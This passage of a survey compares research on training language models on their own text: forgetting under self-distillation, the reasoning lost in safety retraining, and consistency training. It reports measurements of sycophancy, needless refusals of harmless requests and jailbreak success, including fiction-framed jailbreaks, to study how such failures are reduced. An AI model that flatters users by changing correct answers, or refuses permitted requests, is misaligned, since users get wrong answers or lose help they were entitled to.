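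With a moving teacher, the model collapsed during the third task and began to repeat `\boxed` endlessly. The mathematics and science prompts require this command around a final answer, whereas tool use requires an action and its inputs on separate lines. Wang and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which the student writes the familiar command, the teacher gives it a high probability because it has acquired the same tendency from the student, and the next update makes the command even more likely.

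Two more runs support this account. When programming replaced tool use as the third task, the model with a moving teacher scored 54.8% on programming instead of falling to zero, although its tool-use score still fell below 1%. When the researchers left a random 75% of tokens out of the loss, the ten-test average after the third task was 23.5% instead of 0.05%. The loop had less to reinforce because fewer tokens were scored, but the model was still badly damaged.

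Changing the teacher seems to cause the problem only when it happens at every step. In runs on mathematics alone, moving the teacher by 5% per step gave an average of 65.3% on five tests. Updating it by a comparable amount once every ten steps raised the average to 71.8%. Replacing it with the current student every ten steps gave 72.9%, slightly better than the 71.9% from a teacher that stayed frozen throughout.

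Including more tokens in the loss didn't always help, either. SDPO normally computed the loss only on the answer, not on the reasoning before it. Including the reasoning cut the AIME score after mathematics training from 56.4% to 38.1%. For tool use, where the reasoning is short and has a set structure, including it raised the score on a second tool-use test from 76.0% to 80.6%.

### How fair the comparison with GRPO was

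SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's. Both methods used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that the learning rate largely determines the size of each step. GRPO took four smaller steps for each batch, which only partly offsets this difference. Wang and colleagues also found that SDPO changed the weights and the responses more than GRPO did, but a higher learning rate would tend to do that under any method. Joshi and colleagues had shown that a high learning rate could account for most of the forgetting under SFT.

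Other results in the same paper suggest that its settings were harsh. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the first three tasks with SFT, its average over eight tests fell from 51.6% to zero, far worse than any SFT result in the earlier comparisons. Answer format also affected these scores. Before training, the model scored 14.7% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and GRPO on other science questions raised the score to about 59%. Much of that rise probably came from learning the answer format the grader required.

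Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model from another developer, did not collapse. It finished the four tasks at 45.6% with SDPO and a frozen teacher, close to its original 46.0%, whereas GRPO raised its score to 59.9%.

Averaging the weights from before and after training, which worked well for RLHF, also helped here. After SDPO on mathematics, an equal average raised GPQA from 58.7% to 62.3%, nearly its original level, but lowered AIME from 56.4% to 51.7%.

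### What a solution in the prompt does to reasoning

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that self-distillation could damage the ability it was meant to improve. They trained five reasoning models on 15,000 mathematics problems, with a full solution in the teacher's prompt, and tested them on 90 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts at each problem.

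| Model | Before | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

This shows that a model can lose capability while training on its own fresh text, even when all the extra information is correct. The loss is not forgetting in the usual sense, because the training and the tests were both mathematics.

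Kaur and colleagues traced the damage to including the solution in the teacher's prompt. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own fresh answers with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. When the teacher had the same prompt as the student, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher also had the solution, accuracy fell to 35.0%. The student's prompts, the length limit and the teacher model were the same in both runs.

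The likely mechanism is that training discourages the student from reconsidering its approach. A model working on a hard problem often writes "wait" or "but" and tries another approach. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has little reason to do this, so it gives these words a low probability. In one answer that ended correctly, the score for "but" was −12.7, meaning the teacher gave the word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. Training then makes the student use these words less, even though it will have no solution in its prompt at test time. Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 3.9 times per thousand tokens before training and 2.5 times after training with the larger, informed teacher. With the uninformed teacher, the rate barely changed.

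The damage appeared when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because their shorter reasoning fitted the limit. At 32,000 tokens or more, they only matched the originals or did worse. The training answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, but that cannot fully explain the damage, since the uninformed teacher improved the student under the same limit.

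Training did less harm when the teacher received only the final answer instead of the full solution, leaving long reasoning closer to its original state. Turning the reasoning mode off during training avoided the drop in accuracy altogether for Qwen3-4B, which scored 59.0% when the researchers turned it back on for the test. Kaur and colleagues say they have not proved that accuracy falls because the model reconsiders its reasoning less.

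SDFT had a better result with a reasoning model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions and raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT lowered it to 23.5%. The average answer shrank by 9% with SDFT and 29% with SFT. Their demonstrations contained no written reasoning, so the teacher had less guidance. Medical questions may also require less trial and error than competition mathematics. Both differences would make it less harmful for the model to reconsider its reasoning less often.

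### Learning and retention measured separately

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) varied the main design choices together in 1,200 training runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B. Either the student or the teacher wrote the responses, the teacher was frozen or updated at one of four speeds, and the loss used forward or reverse KL divergence. It measured learning as the gain in accuracy on the new task, and retention as the average change on five general tests.

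Two of the five tasks contradicted what the models already knew. One was arithmetic in base nine, with the base left unstated, and the other was a grid task with rotated directions, so that "down" meant left. The remaining three were tool use, chemistry and the same grid task with ordinary directions.

On the contradictory tasks, the models learned more when the teacher wrote the responses than when the student did, by a median of 8 points. The student's responses stayed close to its old behavior and rarely reached the situations where the new rule mattered. On the ordinary tasks, who wrote the responses made little difference to learning. Retention was almost the same either way on both kinds of task, with a median gap of less than a point.

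Fresh text that the student wrote from the plain prompt protected older abilities no better than fresh text from a copy that had the reference answer in its prompt. But both texts come from nearly the same model, so the experiment does not compare the student's own text with text from people or unrelated models.

The teacher's speed had the largest effect on learning. Gains rose and then fell as the teacher moved faster, and the best speed depended on the task and the model. On Qwen, a moving teacher beat a frozen one at every speed up to 10% per step, with a median loss in retention of less than half a point. At 25%, in the setting the researchers examined most closely, accuracy on every task ended no higher than before training. On Ministral, the best speed was 5%, and faster teachers reduced retention more.

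The direction of the KL divergence mattered less overall than the teacher's speed, and its effect depended on the model. On Qwen and base-nine arithmetic, Zuin and colleagues started with a frozen teacher and KL(π‖π̄), the direction in the loss above. Using the best teacher speed raised accuracy by 42.0 points and lowered retention by 0.6. Reversing the direction while keeping the teacher frozen raised accuracy by 5.8 points and lowered retention by 1.9. On Ministral, the reversal did not lower retention on the two tasks the researchers compared in detail.

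SFT on the same reference answers achieved the largest gain in eight of the ten combinations of model and task, but lost 3 to 21 points of retention. Self-distillation usually retained more than SFT at the same gain. Zuin and colleagues conclude that the claim that SDFT consistently outperforms SFT holds for the trade-off between gain and retention, but not for each measure separately. A developer who needs the largest possible gain on a new task may still have to accept the forgetting that comes with SFT.

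### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Teacher | Tasks | Older or general abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Chat model, 7B | Moving average | One, or three in turn | Mostly kept |
| *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* | Qwen3-8B | Frozen or slowly moving | One | Small loss |
| Wang and colleagues | Mostly reasoning models, 4B and 7B | Frozen, or moving at up to 5% | One, or up to four in turn | Heavy loss in long sequences |
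| Kaur and colleagues | Reasoning models, 1.7B to 8B | Copy of the student | One | Not tested; competition mathematics fell |
| Zuin and colleagues | Chat models, 3B and 7B | Frozen, or moving at 2% to 25% | One at a time | Usually better than SFT at equal gain |

The type of model explains part of the pattern. A chat model that answers in a few sentences rarely reconsiders its work, so training can't remove much of that behavior, and the model mostly learns from a demonstration what a good answer looks like. A reasoning model reconsiders far more, so training can remove more. When Kaur and colleagues trained two chat models on the arithmetic game Countdown, both improved slightly at it, while one of the two matching reasoning models got worse.

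A moving teacher drifts a little further from the original model at every step, so an update speed that is safe for a short run may be unsafe for a long one. Even at 1% per step, the original weights make up less than 1% of the teacher after 500 steps. One study can therefore correctly find that a moving teacher helps on a single brief task, while another correctly finds that it collapses over several tasks.

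The number of tasks also matters because habits from one task become errors when the next task needs a different format. They do no visible harm while the format stays the same, which may be why SDPO kept pace with GRPO through mathematics and science. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues trained on chemistry, tool use and medical questions in sequence without a collapse. Their demonstrations came from outside the model and showed the correct format for each task. Wang and colleagues used the model's own successful attempts as the extra information, so a model that had stopped producing valid tool calls had no correct example to learn from.

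Finally, a per-token signal acts on more of the text than a reward does. GRPO provides no training signal on problems where every attempt succeeds, but SDPO does. When an attempt succeeds, SDPO puts that same attempt in the teacher's prompt as the correct solution, and a model tends to assign high probability to text that is already in its prompt. Training may then reinforce the answer's exact wording and formatting. This is an inference from the method, but a related result supports it. When the teacher's prompt always included the student's attempt, the student's answers became less varied and its accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

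To separate this effect from that of the learning rate, researchers would need to repeat the four-task sequence with both methods tuned to the same gain on each task. They would also need to test older abilities more broadly. Of the five general tests that Zuin and colleagues used, four require a model to choose among short answers, and the fifth checks whether it follows simple instructions. These tests could miss a loss of long mathematical reasoning like the one in Kaur's models.

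## Safety training of reasoning models: outside text against the model's own rewording

Training a chat model to reason often makes it less safe, so developers have to teach it to refuse harmful requests again. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability models lose in this retraining. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which is the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct further trained on long chains of reasoning.

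They ran SFT for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, using two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every response begins with the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then refuses. In SafeChain, a DeepSeek reasoning model wrote a long chain of reasoning before each response. The last column shows how often each model gave harmful answers to BeaverTails requests.

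| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SFT on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SFT on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the original chat model. Training on SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points but removed only half of the harmful answers, so the table doesn't establish which dataset would reduce reasoning less at equal safety.

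Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a DeepSeek model of the same size by less, from 55.6% to 54.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that text from a model's own family does less damage. However, the DeepSeek model's safety also improved less, with harmful answers falling only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer.

### Rewording the safety data

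Xie and colleagues test this idea on safety data with a method they call Distribution-Grounded Refinement. The model rewords the reasoning and the final answer of each example separately, following instructions such as "Express this refusal statement in your own words". They keep the original text when a rewording runs past 5,000 tokens or discusses the task of rewording.

Most experiments trained all the weights of s1.1-7B. Besides DirectRefusal, the researchers used STAR-1 and R1-ACT. In STAR-1, DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length about written safety policies. In R1-ACT, the reasoning includes a judgment of whether the request is harmful and, if it is, ends without an answer. The safety score is the average percentage of safe responses on three tests.

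| Training data | Reasoning, outside text | Reasoning, reworded | Safety, outside text | Safety, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Having the model reword the safety data before training recovered about three quarters of the lost reasoning performance on DirectRefusal and more than half on R1-ACT, but only a fifth on STAR-1. A loss of 9 to 16 points remained. Training s1.1-32B on the original DirectRefusal data lowered its average reasoning score from 68.4% to 47.0%, while training it on its own rewording lowered the score to 60.1%.

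Training on reworded DirectRefusal data lowered both models' average safety scores by about 3 points compared with training on the original. This drop was small compared with the reasoning ability that rewording recovered. Most of it came from WildJailbreak, where the 32B model gave safe responses 82.0% of the time instead of 91.6%. But the safety average leaves out BeaverTails, where both R1-ACT models still gave harmful answers to 40% of requests.

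Some of the measured drop in scores may not reflect lost ability. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%, but the model trained on the original R1-ACT scored 4.3% and the one trained on reworded STAR-1 scored 7.6%. Many responses probably hit the 5,000-token limit on reasoning and answer combined before finishing, or gave the answer in a form the grader did not accept.

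### How the loss grows with the amount of outside text

Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of outside text. They trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 or 600 original DirectRefusal examples, and accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. They then kept the total at 600 and raised the share of reworded examples from none to all, which increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

The paper measured how far training had moved the model by comparing its responses to MATH-500 problems with the starting model's. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure overlap in wording, while embedding similarity and BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning. Training on more outside text made the responses less similar to the starting model's, and more rewording generally made them more similar. Unlike drift, these measures use prompts from an old task, so they come closer to measuring forgetting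 directly.

That closeness also makes the correlation between similarity and accuracy weaker evidence about causes. Xie and colleagues attribute the low word overlap to models repeating the safety phrases they had learned. If a model answers a mathematics problem with such a phrase, its answer will be both wrong and unlike the original model's, whatever caused the change.

Both experiments also include a run on 600 original examples and no reworded ones, which should give similar results, but accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. If both figures come from MATH-500, chance in the test questions can't explain a gap that large, though different training examples or random seeds might. The overall trends are larger than this gap, but small differences between neighbouring points mean little.

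### What else rewording changes

Rewording can change how varied the training text is, as well as who wrote it. The original DirectRefusal repeats the same thought 1,000 times per epoch, so five epochs train the model 5,000 times to replace its reasoning with that line. Reworded versions, such as "For safety, I must not answer this question", can differ from one example to the next, and this variety could reduce the damage even if another model had written them.

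Rewording can also change the length and structure of the text. In one STAR-1 example, the original reasoning about a request to break into a gun safe is conversational, includes a "Hmm", and cites the relevant policy. The reworded version is a brief plan with the labels "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan". A fairer test of whether authorship matters would have a different model reword the same examples under the same instructions, but Xie and colleagues report no such run.

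Their test with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, is not a fair comparison either. After training on the original DirectRefusal, the model had exactly the same scores as the starting model on all three tests in the safety average, so it had apparently learned nothing. Training on the reworded version raised safety to 98.7% and left average reasoning at 59.2%, slightly above the starting 57.8%. Rewording combined with a restricted form of training can therefore avoid the loss in reasoning on these tests, but without a working control, we can't tell how much of that is due to the rewording.

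### Ten examples and needless refusals

Using less data might also reduce the capability loss. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on just ten original examples from each dataset and found that it became much safer. They also measured needless refusals with XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Dataset | Examples | Safety | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
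| None | – | 38.3 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5 | 49.8 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3 | 51.8 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4 | 49.2 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4 | 43.8 |

Ten examples can't teach a model much about which requests are dangerous. They probably strengthen a tendency to refuse that the model already had. But that tendency is indiscriminate, and training on ten STAR-1 examples made the model refuse 70% of the harmless requests. The full R1-ACT dataset did best on this measure, probably because it includes 100 harmless requests with helpful answers, whereas the small version contains only ten harmful requests.

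The paper gives no reasoning scores for the ten-example models, so it doesn't show whether using less data avoids the loss in reasoning. It also gives no XSTest scores for models trained on reworded data, so rewording might preserve reasoning but leave the model just as prone to refuse harmless requests.

### Safety reasoning written from scratch

A model can also write its own safety data without an outside response to reword. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) put an instruction before each harmful request telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model reasons and responds, and a separate safety classifier discards unsafe responses. For harmless requests, the model answers without the instruction. They then train the model on all the accepted responses, with the instruction removed.

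The instruction is needed because a model that rarely refuses produces few safe responses to train on. Lee and colleagues sampled five responses per request without the instruction and kept only requests for which all five were safe. Training on that data did not make Qwen3-8B safer, because most of the requests were ones the model already handled well.

In the theory of Shenfeld and colleagues, the safe target closest to the original model keeps the model's own proportions among safe responses. The instruction changes those proportions, which adds KL divergence. Let w be the factor by which the instruction multiplies the probability of each safe response, and let V be the variance of w divided by its squared mean. Lee and colleagues prove that the added divergence is at most the average of log(1 + V) over harmful requests. If the instruction makes one of two equally likely safe responses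 10 times as likely and the other 30 times, V is 0.25 and the limit is 0.22 nats. This is small compared with the 4.6 nats that any training must cover if the model initially refuses 1% of the time.

They used LoRA to train seven Qwen3 and DeepSeek models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results averaged over all seven models. The figure for safety failures combines harmful responses on three tests with needless refusals on XSTest.

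| Training text | Reasoning | Largest loss on any model | Safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | – | 37.0 |
| SafeChain | 62.9 | 5.1 | 37.4 |
| STAR-1 | 63.5 | 3.3 | 28.9 |
| Model's own | 65.5 | 1.0 | 21.0 |

The models' own text gave the best results on both measures, but outside text did far less harm than it did to s1.1-7B. On Qwen3-8B, training on any of the three kinds of text improved reasoning by more than 2 points. Unfamiliar wording also did not reliably cause a loss. STAR-1 was much less predictable to Qwen3-1.7B than the model's own safety data (perplexity 7.35 against 1.55), yet training on STAR-1 left the model's reasoning unchanged.

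An experiment that swapped training data between two models gives stronger evidence that it matters which model wrote the data. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B write safety data with the same method, then trained each model on the other's text. Qwen's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after training on the DeepSeek model's text, and by half a point after training on its own. The DeepSeek model is weaker at reasoning, so Qwen may have picked up some of its weaknesses. But a fall that large would leave Qwen at about 42%, well below the DeepSeek model's own 54%, so imitating a weaker model can't fully explain it.

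The text's content also matters. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the self-written refusals, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's average reasoning score fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, and the model was also less safe. The model wrote the refusals in both runs, so some of the damage from DirectRefusal may come from its lack of reasoning rather than from its outside origin.

*STAR-S* (2026) compares training a model on its own reasoning about safety rules with training it on reasoning about the same rules distilled from three stronger models. The distilled models resisted jailbreaks about as well as the self-taught model or slightly less well, but the comparison did not cover the distilled models' general capabilities.

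### Fixed text against fresh text

ThinkSafe trains on fixed data. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes OPSA, which applies on-policy self-distillation to safety. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, instructed to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones.

They trained all the weights of five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on requests from the same source. These are averages over the five models, in percent:

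| Training text | Reasoning and programming | Harmful responses | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 54.1 | 0.7 |
| SafeChain | 63.8 | 41.3 | 1.6 |
| Model's own, fixed (ThinkSafe) | 64.8 | 17.2 | 9.9 |
| Model's own, fresh (OPSA) | 67.9 | 12.5 | 7.0 |

Fixed self-written text preserved only one point more capability than outside text, and on two of the five models it preserved less. But it made the models much safer than outside text did, with a similar loss of capability. Fresh self-written text eliminated almost all of the average loss.

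OPSA also changes the training signal, so timing alone does not explain its advantage. More than half of the 3 points comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that each model attempted only once.

OPSA's fresh text does little for safety unless the teacher's instruction makes the teacher copy much safer than the student. Fu and colleagues counted how often an instruction turned a model's unsafe response into a safe one before any training. For Qwen3-0.6B, one instruction did so for 11% of requests and another for 78%. Models trained with the weaker instruction still gave harmful responses on 73% of one test, compared with 5% for models trained with the stronger one.

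In a later study, *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran several methods on two Qwen3 models and one DeepSeek model and found a smaller advantage for fresh text. They proposed neither ThinkSafe nor OPSA, so they had less reason to favour either. The table averages their main results over the three models.

| Training | Reasoning and programming | Harmful requests resisted | Needless refusals |
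|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 57.0 | 0.9 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 65.4 | 91.0 | 21.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 66.4 | 81.0 | 3.2 |
| OPSA | 66.4 | 92.9 | 9.9 |
| GRPO | 65.9 | 88.1 | 9.7 |
| EOPSA | 67.6 | 95.1 | 9.0 |

ThinkSafe and OPSA reduced capability equally here. OPSA made the models safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests. On the DeepSeek model, SFT on STAR-1 lowered capability by 0.4 points and ThinkSafe lowered it by 1.9, so outside text did slightly less harm than the model's own. DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's reasoning and was also the source of the DeepSeek model's training data, which fits the earlier results for text from closely related models.

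Liu and colleagues designed EOPSA after finding that much of the teacher's signal was unrelated to safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence between teacher and student, and 71% of those tokens were punctuation, function words and other tokens unrelated to refusing. EOPSA trains on only about 2% of tokens, such as those where the teacher would switch from complying to refusing. It also cuts responses short while the teacher still cannot steer a long unsafe response back to safety. EOPSA lost the least capability, but its lead of about a point is close to the variation between repeated test runs.

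Training on fixed text is much faster than sampling new responses during training. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues needed about 3 hours for ThinkSafe, 21 for GRPO and 37 for on-policy self-distillation. The average reasoning score was 45.0% before training, 44.0% after ThinkSafe and 45.7% after either on-policy method. Adding a KL penalty on harmless requests raised ThinkSafe's score to 45.5% and took less than half an hour more. The penalty improved the score almost as much as sampling new responses did.

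### Reinforcement learning for safety

The effect of RL on reasoning varies between studies. GRPO slightly improved reasoning in experiments by Lee's group but lowered it by an average of 2.2 points in those by Liu's group. In Liu's runs on Qwen3-4B, GRPO lowered reasoning by 2.8 points and SFT on STAR-1 lowered it by 2.0, so on-policy sampling did not guarantee a smaller drop.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. Their RL stage rewards a model for assessing the request, avoiding harmful content, keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering safe help. It also trains on mathematics and programming problems and uses gradient projection to protect reasoning. Unlike the earlier version for DPO, this projection changes the safety gradient only when following it would make reasoning worse.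 Because the models train on reasoning throughout and start with SFT on a stronger model's safety text, the result is weak evidence about the effect of self-written text alone.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared RL and SFT on the same STAR-1 prompts, using a learned reward model for RL. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses risky requests, and the reasoning score is the average of four tests.

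| Model and training | AIR-Bench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, none | 26% | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B, SFT on STAR-1 | 59% | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B, RL | 66% | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 40% | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT on STAR-1 | 51% | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL | 58% | 68.5 |

RL did better on both measures, though only slightly on reasoning. The study did not test for needless refusals. The SFT results are more surprising, because training on outside text did not lower scores on average. The choice of dataset still mattered, since SFT on R2D-R1, another collection of safety reasoning, lowered Qwen3-8B's average by nearly 8 points.

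In the rewording experiments, s1.1-7B lost 17 points after training on STAR-1. Jia and colleagues used the same dataset, but with a tenth of the learning rate and batches of 256, so five epochs amounted to only about 20 updates. Their models also differ from s1.1-7B, which learned its long reasoning from a small SFT dataset and may lose it more easily. Repeating the rewording experiments at the lower learning rate would show how much capability loss is left for rewording to prevent.

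## Training against sycophancy and jailbreaks: old, fixed and fresh responses

Safety training often fails when the wording of a request changes. A model that refuses a plainly worded dangerous request may comply when the user presents it as fiction, a simple jailbreak. A model that answers a factual question correctly may change its answer to one the user seems to prefer, a form of sycophancy. In both cases the model already behaves well on a simpler version of the prompt, so its response to that version can serve as the training example. Developers can therefore compare training on responses from an older model, responses the model wrote once before training, and responses it writes throughout training.

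### How consistency training works

Suppose a user asks whether Saturn or Jupiter is the larger planet and adds that they think it is Saturn. The clean prompt leaves out the opinion, and the wrapped prompt includes it. The model answers the clean prompt and is then trained with ordinary SFT to give the same answer to the wrapped one. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is the plain harmful request, which the model refuses, and the wrapped prompt is the disguised version. Developers don't have to write any responses, but they must check that the model behaves well on the clean prompts, because this training can also make a model consistently unsafe.

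As with rewording, the model wrote the response under one prompt but trains on it with another, so training on its own text can still require a large change.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The training data combined 10,000 examples from multiple-choice questions with 10,000 of the model's own answers to general instructions, added to preserve its ability to follow instructions. The user's suggested answer was random and so sometimes right, which meant the model could learn to ignore it but not to always reject it.

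They also trained a control model on its own answers to clean prompts, with no wrapping. The middle column shows how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it.

| Model | Effect of the suggestion (points) | Accuracy on clean questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 62.9 |
| Control | 16 | 61.1 |
| Consistency training | 3 | 61.5 |

Consistency training almost eliminated the effect of the suggestion and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The control model lost slightly more accuracy, although its training gave it nothing new to learn. The loss therefore seems to come from SFT on the model's own samples, as in Thinking Machines' test, rather than from learning to ignore the user's opinion.

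The model may also have learned to ignore too much. On tasks that require it to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. Its score on a general test of instruction following stayed about the same, at 8.35 out of 10 before training and 8.41 after, but was 8.25 when Chua and colleagues left the general instructions out of the training data.

### Sycophancy training with an older model's responses

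Developers often reuse a dataset that an earlier model wrote. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two risks of this. The responses may follow rules that the developer has since changed, and they may be worse than what the new model can write. The Google DeepMind team tested the second risk on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model run with its reasoning mode off.

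They call a model's own responses "fresh" if the starting model wrote them just before training. Fresh responses are still fixed, because the model does not write new ones during training. The old responses in the sycophancy experiment were the ones GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for Chua's group. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions on which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion, then its MMLU accuracy without any suggestion.

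| Model | Before training | Old responses | Own fixed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

Training on a model's own responses led to higher MMLU accuracy than training on old ones for all five models. It also produced more resistance to sycophancy than old ones did in every model except the smallest, where the two were equal. The comparison is especially clear for Gemma 2 2B, which learned equally well from both datasets but lost 8 points on MMLU only when trained on the old one.

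Flash lost 24 points after training on old responses, while the three middle-sized models lost less than 2 points or improved slightly. Flash had the most ability to lose and might have learned to reproduce GPT-3.5's mistakes, but Gemma 3 27B was also much stronger than GPT-3.5 and lost only 1.7 points after training on the same responses.

The training settings probably contributed to Flash's loss. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and kept the run with the best harmonic mean of resistance and MMLU accuracy on validation data. Untrained Flash scored 88.1 on this measure in the final test, while the best run on old responses scored 73.2. A very low learning rate would have left the model almost unchanged, with a score close to 88, so the search probably didn't include a low enough rate. Flash's own responses were still much safer to train on at the settings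 the researchers tried.

Besides being older, the old responses come from another company's model, which is less capable and has its own style. Replacing them therefore changes the author, style and quality of the answers together, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the damage.

A third method in the same study trained on no responses at all. Activation consistency training compares the model's internal activations as it reads the two prompts. For the tokens at the end that both prompts share, it minimises the average of

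‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is an activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the matching activation in the starting model. This reduced sycophancy about as well as training on the model's own responses. But it lowered MMLU by 2.5 points on Flash and 2.4 on Gemma 2 2B, more than own responses did on either model. Some capability loss can therefore occur even when the model has no unfamiliar text to imitate.

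### Jailbreak training with the previous generation's responses

For jailbreaks, the old responses came from more closely related models. Gemma 3 trained on responses by Gemma 2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers kept only requests that a model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

The table averages two tests of jailbreak resistance and two tests with harmless requests that look harmful. The MMLU scores before training come from the sycophancy experiment.

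| Model | Training responses | Successful attacks (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 70.1 | 93.8 | 65.9 |
| | Old | 11.3 | 82.8 | 64.3 |
| | Own, fixed | 27.0 | 89.2 | 65.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 66.0 | 95.1 | 81.4 |
| | Old | 11.8 | 76.6 | 81.1 |
| | Own, fixed | 14.7 | 91.2 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 57.5 | 93.8 | 90.3 |
| | Old | 12.6 | 85.1 | 84.9 |
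| | Own, fixed | 5.7 | 75.5 | 85.4 |

The Gemma models answered more harmless requests after training on their own responses, but Flash answered more after training on old ones. On one of the two tests of harmless requests, Flash answered 87.5% after training on old responses and 73.1% after training on its own.

In each of the three models, the dataset that prevented more attacks also caused more needless refusals. The datasets may therefore have moved the models to different points on a similar trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Irpan and colleagues note that other settings for training Flash on its own responses improved safety less but also caused fewer needless refusals. The exception is Gemma 3 27B, where training on the model's own responses allowed only 3 points more attacks but preserved almost 15 points more helpfulness. Comparing the datasets at the same rate of successful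 attacks would show whether one is better.

Irpan and colleagues describe the evidence about old responses as mixed and suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was far more outdated than Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemma 2, so its text may have done more damage. The choice of measure may also matter, since MMLU scores were lower with old responses on all three models while the refusal results were mixed. But those gaps are only 0.5 to 1.6 points, so chance could explain any one of them.

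The MMLU loss is larger when measured against the original model. Flash scored about 5 points lower after jailbreak training on either dataset, but only 1 point lower after sycophancy training on its own responses. A likely reason is that the jailbreak data contained only refusals, while the sycophancy data gave the model practice with multiple-choice questions. The researchers deliberately left out harmless requests with helpful answers, which developers normally add to prevent needless refusals.

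### Resampling at every step

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replace the fixed responses with new ones at every step. The student answers the wrapped prompt, x̃, and a frozen copy of the starting model scores that answer while reading the clean prompt, x. For each token yₜ, the method calculates

δₜ = log π(yₜ|x̃, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π0(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

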